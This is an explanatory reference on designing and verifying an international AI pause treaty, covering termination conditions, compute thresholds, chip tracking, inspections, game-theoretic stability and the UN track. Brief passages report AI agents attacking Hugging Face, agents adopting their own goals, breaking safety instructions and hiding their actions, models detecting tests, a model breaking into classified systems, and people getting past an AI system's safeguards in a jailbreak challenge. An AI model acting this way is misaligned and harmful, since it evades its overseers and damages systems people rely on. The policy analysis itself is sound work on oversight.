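Finke examined how comparable agreements end, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty, and they mostly dealt with members who wanted to leave early. An AI agreement needs such conditions because it would halt valuable work that its members want to resume once it is safe. Members may also sign for different reasons. A government that fears mass unemployment and one that fears losing control of AI could disagree about when the danger has passed.

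A fixed end date is the easiest condition for lifting the halt toverify, but AI would not necessarily be safer by then, and companies could use the time to prepare for a race when the limits end. An absence of accidents would also be weak evidence of safety, since more powerful systems might still be dangerous. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also cause an accident on purpose.

Progress in safety is the most relevant condition and one of the hardest to measure. In one experiment Finke cites, people spent 3,000 hours trying to get past an AI system's safeguards, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If passing the first test had been the condition for lifting a limit, governments would have lifted it too soon.

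Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If members could not agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study damage to the ozone layer. They agreed binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses this order, setting the limits first and the conditions for lifting them later.

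The two designs differ most in what happens when governments disagree. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the halt continues, and either the United States or China can keep it going indefinitely. Under Finke's, the limits lapse, so a government that wants to race only has to refuse an extension. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Governments would probably be more willing to sign a five-year commitment, even if the longer one would be safer.

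### Lost benefits and the American lead

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their plan. It would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead. It would also hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and create some opportunities for authoritarian rule.

Under the treaty, people would keep the models they already use, and developers could still build specialised systems. Society would lose whatever better general-purpose models might have achieved, perhaps including treatments for serious diseases. Scher and colleagues reply that people would not accept a 10% chance of human extinction in any other field.

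The argument for a halt depends on both the size of the risk and how much a halt would reduce it. Suppose that superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing extinction if companies build it now and a 5% chance if they build it after a halt. The benefit of the halt is then five percentage points, less any chance that the halt itself causes a catastrophe, such as a war or a permanent dictatorship. The benefit also depends on how well researchers use the time.

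Some critics expect alignment researchers to make poor use of the time a halt would give them. These researchers learn a great deal by experimenting on capable models, and they had little to experiment on before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. AI might also do much of the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be untrustworthy or unable to solve the hard problems, while systems that could solve them would be more dangerous to build. The exemption for safety testing might allow some larger experiments, but either Council member could veto them.

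In Washington, the biggest obstacle may be giving up the lead over China. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to negotiate with Xi for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence (Sanders, 2026). Trump said the same day that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty*.

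Under the draft, the United States would keep part of its advantage, because it could still run existing models on its much larger stock of chips, though it could no longer train much better ones. Scher and colleagues would add that a lead is worthless if it ends in a superintelligence nobody controls. That is a good reply to someone who shares their fear, but it will not persuade a president who calls the technology "almost completely good", as VOA reported.

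### Surveillance and war

*AI pause will likely backfire* warns that enforcing a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. The draft treaty gives some grounds for this concern, since it would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies. About 70,000 people attend the top conferences, and tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

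Scher and colleagues reply that the current path is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They would also keep the monitoring narrow and add protections for whistleblowers. Watching several thousand specialists is compatible with a free society, and governments already do something similar with nuclear secrets. But if algorithms kept improving despite the research ban, officials would have to watch many more people and much smaller computers. An indefinite halt also gives a government decades to misuse those powers.

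The draft's provisions on force raise a more immediate danger. In MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), the agreement's supporters compare it to a defensive military alliance formed by former rivals against an urgent common threat. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling out when members may use force makes the threat of force more believable and helps prevent abuse. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but those strikes ended most inspections there.

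A strike on a Chinese or American data centre would be far more dangerous, since both countries have nuclear weapons. The attacker would decide for itself whether its evidence was credible. The Council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker with a seat could block any finding against it. A promise not to retaliate, signed years earlier, would probably do little to restrain a country that had just been bombed.

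### Limits that age before anyone signs

Scher and colleagues set their limits low partly because algorithms could improve before an agreement took effect, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. If the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3 fell threefold in the year after its release, a legal run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would now produce a model about as good.

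That rate may be far too low. An analysis MIRI published in December 2025 suggested that the compute needed to catch up with existing models might fall 60-fold a year. A training run within the treaty's limit would then match a run that used 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a year earlier, well above the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed. The technical body could lower the limits, but at that rate it would have to do so every few months, and the 16-chip limit would fall to one chip in about eight months.

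*The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI developer Cohere, objects more broadly that training compute is a poor guide to both capability and risk. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

A limit on training also does not restrict existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues focused on new training because they judged that running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that if developers trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive monitoring. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A ban on new training would not stop those agents from attacking again, so a 2027 version of the draft would need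 rules on how people run the strongest existing models.

### Doubts about the premise

These drawbacks are harder to justify to someone who thinks that superintelligence is far away or unlikely to kill anyone. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which a minority of respondents from leading AI conferences (38%) saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

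In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. They expect people to keep control by ordinary means, such as audits and limits on what systems may do. They would rather make society more resilient than try to stop the technology from spreading, which they think would concentrate power. Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarises the blunter criticism that real AI systems have already disproved the assumptions behind the case for a pause, and that people need practical experience to build defences.

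The second criticism is overstated, because the safe behaviour of today's models is weak evidence about how much more capable ones would behave. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt sudden economic change, but a weaker reason to doubt the risk of losing control, since a dangerous system could cause harm before most businesses had started using it. Capabilities have also advanced quickly. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of its classified systems within hours. That makes it harder to argue that dangerous AI is far away, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would act against people.

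Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop early because nobody can tell how close the danger is. A government that doubts the danger exists would have little reason to accept the fourth stage, but it could still accept the first two, since tracking chips and giving notice of large training runs would also help against cyberattacks and weapons development.

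## How compliance with limits on AI could be checked

The draft treaty would work only if the United States and China could each tell whether the other was obeying it. They would need to know where the AI chips are, what they are being used for and what researchers are working on. Methods for checking declared chips in known buildings are improving, but small undeclared sites remain very hard to find.

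Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any group of chips powerful enough to break an agreement must be under supervision. They compare eight proposals and find that most of the attention goes to chips whose owners have declared them. Less goes to the search for hidden chips, which they expect to fail first.

### How small a cluster matters

An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a real training run might use half of that capacity. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, therefore perform

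16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5 = 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second.

At that speed they need about two weeks to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where monitoring would begin, and about four years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, where the ban would begin. Scher and colleagues estimate one week and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast.

Four years is too slow to be much use to anyone trying to cheat, but 64 chips could reach the banned level in a year, and about 770 could reach it in a month. The table compares the treaty's limit with MacAskill's much higher proposed limit for an international AGI project. The last column draws on Koopmanschap and Barten and on Scher and colleagues.

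| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years | Very unlikely |
| 100 | 8 months | 630 years | Unlikely |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years | Uncertain |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 6 years | Probably, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months | Yes, and it is difficult to hide |

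Breaking a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP within a year would take about 63,000 H100s, which satellites would probably find. Breaking a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the same time would take about 63. The treaty's low limit gives more protection against dangerous models, but inspectors must find clusters far smaller than satellites can reliably detect.

Better algorithms make the search harder. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling threefold a year, then in two years 16 H100s would be able to train the equivalent of today's 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP model in a little over five months, and in four years they would be able to do it in 18 days. At the 60-fold rate in MIRI's later analysis, the same cluster would need about 24 days after one year. Failing to enforce the treaty's ban on research would therefore also weaken its limits on chips.

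Better chips would make compliance harder to check. The treaty sets its limits in H100-equivalents, so three of Nvidia's newer GB200 superchips, each worth about five H100s, would nearly reach the amount allowed without monitoring. Newer chips also do more computation per watt. If efficiency doubled, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would draw 5 megawatts (MW) instead of 10 and be harder to spot.

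### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the advanced processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Under the draft treaty, member governments would update a register of the clusters on their territory every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any planned chip transfer. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system would work today because members could halt production at any factory inspectors could not track.

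Chips already sold are harder to account for. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Epoch AI's count, researchers traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving something like a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. Even when investigators know who owns the chips, they may not know which building the chips are in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total, though its researchers were not looking for smaller sites.

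Some of the missing chips are smuggled. A *Financial Times* investigation found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars. Smuggling makes sales records unreliable, and a treaty's register of chips would start from those records. A Chinese company would also hesitate to declare chips that it had bought illegally under American law. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for owners who came forward early.

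#### Satellite images and electricity records

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

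Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company can easily see a constant 10 MW load, although cryptocurrency mines and factories can look much the same. A 100 kW load, enough for a hundred chips, does not stand out among those of millions of ordinary business customers.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites. But the sites in that study were not hidden, and a government that hid one could make it harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

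#### Asking a chip where it is

Each advanced chip contains a secret key that it can use to prove its identity. A trusted server at a known location can send the chip a message and time its reply. Light travels 3,000 km in ten milliseconds, so a reply within that time proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. A slower reply is inconclusive because networks also cause delays.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5–12.5 million a year to run. Engineers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s. The method works only once a chip is installed and online, so it cannot detect a theft during shipping. A capable adversary might also interfere with the timing.

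The US government may soon require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to add the Chip Security Act, which would impose this requirement, to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act was not yet law. The same week, Nvidia said that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install software that can locate the chips for American audits.

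China would not accept an American company's software as proof that the United States was keeping a treaty, and would surely object to installing it in China. Both countries would need servers and software they could examine. Even then, the method would only cover registered chips. Investigators might notice if one of these stopped replying, but they would not know to expect a reply from an unregistered chip.

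#### Visits and returned chips

Inspectors can visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with the register and check that the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but intrusive and expensive. Visits can also miss cheating. In a 2026 smuggling case, American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server company Super Micro deceived inspectors during a visit. Live video is cheaper but less trustworthy, because AI can generate fake images. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use it between visits and send people when something looked wrong.

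Another proposal is to choose a few chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing a few more would cause little disruption. Nobody has used this method to enforce export controls. Under a treaty, a neutral office could receive the chips instead, and inspectors would never have to enter the data centre.

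### Checking what the chips are doing

If inspectors could not tell what a data centre's chips were doing, they could require the owner to switch the chips off and check that they stayed off. This would be reliable but wasteful, so most research is on ways to let permitted work continue.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and rated how close each was to being used. The table shows those most relevant to checking what chips do.

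| Method | What it could establish | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Classifying work by power use and data traffic | Whether a job looks like training | Usable now if the owner cooperates |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared machines are there | Usable now |
| Counting operations on the chip | How much compute a job used | Needs research and development |
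| Proof of training | Whether the declared training run really happened | Needs research and development |
| Joint cryptographic approval | That several governments agreed to a run before it began | An idea only |

The methods a treaty needs most are the least developed. Ansari's ratings come from published research, so they would miss any secret government work.

Automatic classification of computing jobs is more developed than most verification methods. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and the software misclassifies 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs. It would catch 95 training jobs and raise 495 false alarms. Inspectors would have to check 590 jobs, about five-sixths of them false alarms. Classification is therefore better for choosing what to inspect than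 for proving a violation. Nobody has properly tested it against data centre owners who try to mislead it.

#### Re-running part of the work

A developer could prove how it trained a model by keeping detailed records. Its computers would save the model's weights at intervals, along with the training code and the order of the data. The developer would give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone later changed the record. Inspectors would then choose some intervals at random and repeat the training from the saved weights. If the records were accurate, they should get nearly the same result.

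Checking a run by repeating parts of it can take little compute. Suppose a run has 10,000 equal intervals and the developer has falsified 5% of them. Repeating 100 random intervals uses 1% of the original compute and has about a 99% chance of including a false one (1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>). To protect the developer's secrets, the verifier could repeat the intervals on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Researchers still need to develop a version of this method that is efficient and provably secure against a dishonest developer.

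Sampling cannot detect work that the developer left out of the records. To find such work, inspectors could account for chip time much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. A thousand chips provide 24,000 chip-hours a day, and the owner would have to explain all of them as training, customer use or idle time. This works because the owner can use each chip-hour only once.

#### Monitors on the chip and beside it

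A rival government would need more evidence than the chip owner's logs. One proposed design puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a sealed case. This processor would count the chip's operations, check everything going in and out, and could stop the chip if a job lacked permission. If somebody opened the case, the processor would erase its secret keys.

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Scher and colleagues hope that engineers could instead add the mechanisms to existing chips in one or two years, if inspectors had already located those chips.

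Monitoring devices attached to a data centre's power and network cables could work even if its chips have no built-in security. They may therefore suit an early agreement better, though inspectors would have to confirm that no connection bypassed them.

No device is likely to withstand tampering by a government that owns it and has a specialised laboratory. Ansari argues that it doesn't have to, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find, as with the IAEA's seals. Altering thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. A flaw introduced at the factory would be a greater danger, because it could affect every chip at once.

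These checks may also become harder because developers increasingly improve a model's results by letting it compute for longer after training. A rule that covers only training would not limit this computation, and the patterns that distinguish training from ordinary use may become less clear.

### Checking what researchers are working on

Much of the research that improves algorithms needs few chips. Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking that researchers obey a ban. Eight address secret projects, twelve monitor declared organisations, five check the use of declared chips, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some, such as having national leaders declare secret AI research a serious offence, would discourage violations without detecting them.

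#### People who might report a secret project

Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the best ways to find a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer the same share of fines to people who report chip smuggling, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Scher suggests also offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

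Inspectors could interview researchers, as they can staff at chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An official from the researcher's own country might attend to prevent abuse, though a nervous researcher would then be less likely to speak freely. Scher also lists lie detectors, whose reliability is unproven, and search warrants from an international judge approved by the host country.

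Whistleblowing arrangements could begin quickly, but they would not work equally well everywhere. An American engineer who wanted to report a violation could turn to newspapers, courts and members of Congress, while a Chinese engineer would take a much greater risk. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for about 15 years before a defector revealed its scale. The American government might reasonably fear that whistleblowers would expose its violations but not China's.

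#### Inside declared laboratories

Known AI companies are easier to monitor. Inspectors could work there full time, as they have at every American nuclear power station since 1978. Companies could register research plans in advance, and several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no forbidden work was under way. These statements are cheap but would do little against a well-organised deception.

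Scher gives the highest priority in this group to having AI review the companies' code. The AI could report only suspected violations, so human inspectors would not need to read all of it. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. But inspectors would need to know that the AI had seen all the code and that nobody had manipulated it.

Monitoring large data centres could also help expose research done elsewhere. A secret group might discover a better algorithm using a few chips, but would need many more to make full use of it. If inspectors checked the code of every large declared training run for unfamiliar methods, the group could not use its discovery in one without attracting attention, though it could still use it on hidden chips.

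Inspectors might also test models for improvements that the declared compute and methods could not explain. Finding such improvements would justify an investigation but not prove a violation, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities and some models can detect when they are being tested.

Scher guesses that making the research illegal would by itself reduce total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. The estimate is speculative and does not cover secret research ordered by a government.

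AI companies are also automating their research. A secret project run mostly by AI would have few employees who could report it or give interviews, so inspectors would have to rely more on finding its chips. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification. But automation also helps inspectors, because close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer objections than surveillance of people.

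### When inspection threatens the inspected state

According to Gan's summary of their 2020 paper, Coe and Vaynman argued that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan's uranium surveys partly because they could reveal targets. AI inspections could expose more than that. An inspector who learned how a data centre worked might learn how to hack it, and armed forces and intelligence agencies also use some data centres.

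If what inspectors learn lowers each state's payoff by *h* in the race game from the beginning of this reference, honest restraint is worth 3 − *h*, while racing without an agreement is still worth 1. A state will therefore sign only if *h* is less than 2. A state that signs and then cheats also loses *h*, so deterring it still requires the chance of detection, *p*, to exceed one third.

More intrusive inspections raise both *p* and *h*. An agreement is possible only if some form of inspection brings *p* above one third while keeping *h* below 2. If no form does, both states will race, even though each would prefer an agreement that both kept.

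#### Learning less while proving as much

Several of the methods above are meant to raise *p* more than *h*. Timing a chip's reply to a server reveals only the chip's maximum distance from that server. An AI can review code and show inspectors only suspected violations. Inspectors can repeat part of a training run on a neutral cluster without taking the model away.

Another approach is confidential computing, which uses a protected area on some chips. Software there can check a fact about a job, such as how much compute it used, and send out a signed answer without revealing the code or data. Nvidia's H100 has such a feature, but Ansari found that existing versions did not yet support jobs that run on many chips at once, which include every frontier training run. Researchers have also repeatedly found security flaws in similar features on ordinary processors.

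A check that relies on a protected chip would require both governments to trust whoever made it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording evidence of all the data entering and leaving a cluster, without depending on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could later compare this evidence with the owner's account of what the chips did. The method would not detect chips that the owner never declared.

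Mechanisms that let outsiders turn chips off create a further security problem. A country would be reluctant to run its economy on chips that a rival could disable, and most of the companies able to build these mechanisms are American. Requiring several governments to approve a shutdown would reduce this risk but slow the response to a violation.

Most of these techniques protect secrets at places the inspectors already know about. To look for a hidden cluster, inspectors may need to enter a military base or an intelligence agency, where there is more to protect. Managed access, the system of covering equipment and removing papers during chemical inspections, would help somewhat. A government can more easily let inspectors confirm that a room contains no AI chips than let them study a working cluster, so it might accept a search for chips alone in places where it would not accept a full inspection.

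### Why an agreement may become harder to keep

The leader in AI must detect cheating before the follower catches up, and in Gan's model the time available shrinks as a pause goes on. Two countries stop improving their AI for 36 months while their stocks of compute continue to double every six months. The follower, which starts six months behind, would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it cheated from the first day, 8.6 months if it waited a year and 5.7 months if it waited two.

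Let *w* be the length of the period in months and *m* the rate of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that monitoring would reveal an active secret project. The chance of discovering the project in time is

1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>.

With Gan's payoffs, this must be at least 32% to deter cheating, which requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. Halving *w*, the time available to respond, therefore doubles the monitoring required.

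Monitoring also costs money. Gan assumes that each country pays 27*m*, while cooperation is worth 1.5 more to it than a race. Neither will pay more than it gains, so

27 × 0.383/*w* ≤ 1.5,

which means that *w* must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below this after 18.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement was worth.

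The table shows how this date moves when Gan changes one assumption at a time. The changes are not cumulative.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
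| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | It cannot start |

Joint safety research reduces the incentive to cheat by making cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable. The model stops applying at 31.8 months, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

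The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. Gan also assumes that inspectors never make a false accusation and that a country loses something important as soon as its rival passes it. In Gan's example, a follower that overtook the paused leader would still reach the final level of AI later than the leader. Secretly moving ahead would therefore be worthwhile only if a temporary lead was useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack.

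A more dangerous race could make the agreement less stable. When Gan uses the much higher risk of catastrophe from the scenario behind the model, the leader would at first rather tolerate cheating than resume the race. Its threat to resume racing is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation can be sustained from month 6.1, but only until month 10.4.

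The general argument that monitoring must keep improving while countries add chips is stronger than any of these dates. Freezing the number of chips would remove that need, though better algorithms could create it too.

Gan counts the money and other resources spent on monitoring, but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. After 12 months, cooperation is worth only 0.3 more to each country than a race, once the resources spent on monitoring are subtracted. If inspections also caused each country a security loss of 0.3, the agreement would end after about a year instead of 18.9 months. Methods that protect secrets could therefore make an agreement last longer even if they did not detect more cheating.

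Sealed monitors on chips might be able to check compliance, but by the estimates Ansari cites, they would take at least five and a half years to develop and spread, which is longer than the whole pause in Gan's example. Governments that wanted to rely on them would have to pay for the work well before agreeing on any limits, or start with human inspectors and accept that the inspectors would see more than the monitors would reveal.

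## The United Nations track and governments' calls for an international AI body

An agreement with inspectors needs an organisation to employ them, and the United Nations is the obvious candidate because nearly every state already belongs to it. By December 2026 the UN had a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI, both purely advisory, and 32 governments had asked UN member states to consider something stronger. Neither the United States nor China was among the governments that launched this request, and the United States had voted against appointing the panel's members.

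### An agency postponed

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts from governments, companies and universities. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office within the UN Secretariat, among other things. The body did not recommend an international AI agency, but it thought governments might need an institution with powers to monitor AI, verify compliance and enforce rules if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

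This put off the question of who would decide that the risks had become serious enough. Governments that wait for proof of danger may also get their agency too late, because setting one up takes years. The experts' caution is understandable, though, because in 2024 governments were ready to accept a panel but showed little interest in admitting inspectors.

UN members agreed that same month, in the Global Digital Compact, to create the panel and the dialogue. Diplomats then negotiated the details for months. The UN General Assembly adopted the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025.

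The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve three-year terms. Their job is to analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. They publish a yearly report, and shorter briefs when something important happens. They may describe a policy's probable effects but may not tell governments to adopt it. They have no right to demand models or records from companies.

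The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers compare policies and discuss cooperation. It cannot make rules.

Neither body may deal with military AI. *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (United Nations, 2025), a draft from July 2025, already included that limit. The limit probably made the resolution easier to accept, but it excludes much of what drives the race between the United States and China. It is also hard to apply to frontier models, which armies and civilians both use.

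The agreement of August 2025 did not extend to the choice of members. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not block the appointments because the Assembly decides such matters by majority. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This objection was consistent with the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the administration complained in the plan that too many international efforts favoured burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies.

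### The panel's first year

The panel published its preliminary report at the beginning of July 2026, after about three months of work. It found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15%, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026) also cites the panel's findings that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, and that 91% of notable models came from the private sector. The panel also warned that most countries lack the expertise to inspect the AI systems they depend on.

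The panel's first brief, on 21 September, dealt with the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allowed it to. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the panel found all three together in a real system. The panel first blamed neglect of basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

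In 2023, Ho and colleagues feared that such a body would suffer from unsettled science and political interference. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) deals with the first problem by recording where scientists disagree as well as where they agree. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, which helps with the second.

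The AI panel's independence makes its conclusions easier for governments to ignore. In the climate panel on which it is loosely modelled, governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This is slow, and officials sometimes weaken the wording, but governments cannot easily reject a text they have accepted. The AI panel produced a brief about two months after the attack became known, which would have been almost impossible under the climate panel's rules, but no government has endorsed the brief's conclusions.

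### What governments asked for in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a debate on AI governance before. The Dialogue ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of governance, as Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported, but created no new obligations.

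The preparations were more informative than the conclusion. The organisers received more than 1,500 written contributions. Governments put building up their own institutions and skills first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Mediafax's *Semnal de alarmă la ONU*. The governments' priority is reasonable for a country that makes no frontier models and whose hospitals and schools could benefit from them. But a UN agency answering to all its members would therefore face constant pressure to spend its time and money on access to AI instead of limits on it.

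China supports the UN's role. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and said countries should be free to choose AI products without having to take sides (EIN Presswire's *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026)). This position appeals to the many developing countries that use Chinese models, and China gives up little by taking it, since neither UN body can inspect a Chinese laboratory. China's support for the UN is therefore poor evidence of what it would accept from an agency with inspectors.

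### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, the day the panel published its brief, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Its signatories want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds.

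The last request revives the idea of an agency, which the advisory body had postponed, but the text is much weaker than Støre's comparison with the IAEA suggests. The text creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026). The institution would "enable" verification, which could mean anything from sending inspectors to publishing a manual.

The thresholds also differ from those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which limits compute. Inspectors can work out how much compute a training run will use before it finishes. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a bank's computers without help. This is closer to the danger itself, but someone has to test the model before anyone can tell whether it crosses the threshold.

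The institution would then learn that a model had crossed a threshold only if its developer, or a national institute with access to it, reported the result. The developer would most likely be American, so the system would depend on a government that did not sign. The states would respond only by meeting, which could still be valuable if governments had agreed beforehand what each would do next, such as pausing the model's release until other countries had secured their power grids. The signatories have not proposed such a plan.

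Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch. They included much of northern Europe, along with Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. By the Bridgetown summit in November, support had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

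These governments have some bargaining power. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's chipmaking machines, and the European Union is a large market for American AI companies. But the signatories offered no benefits exclusive to members, and did not say what would happen to a country or company that refused to take part.

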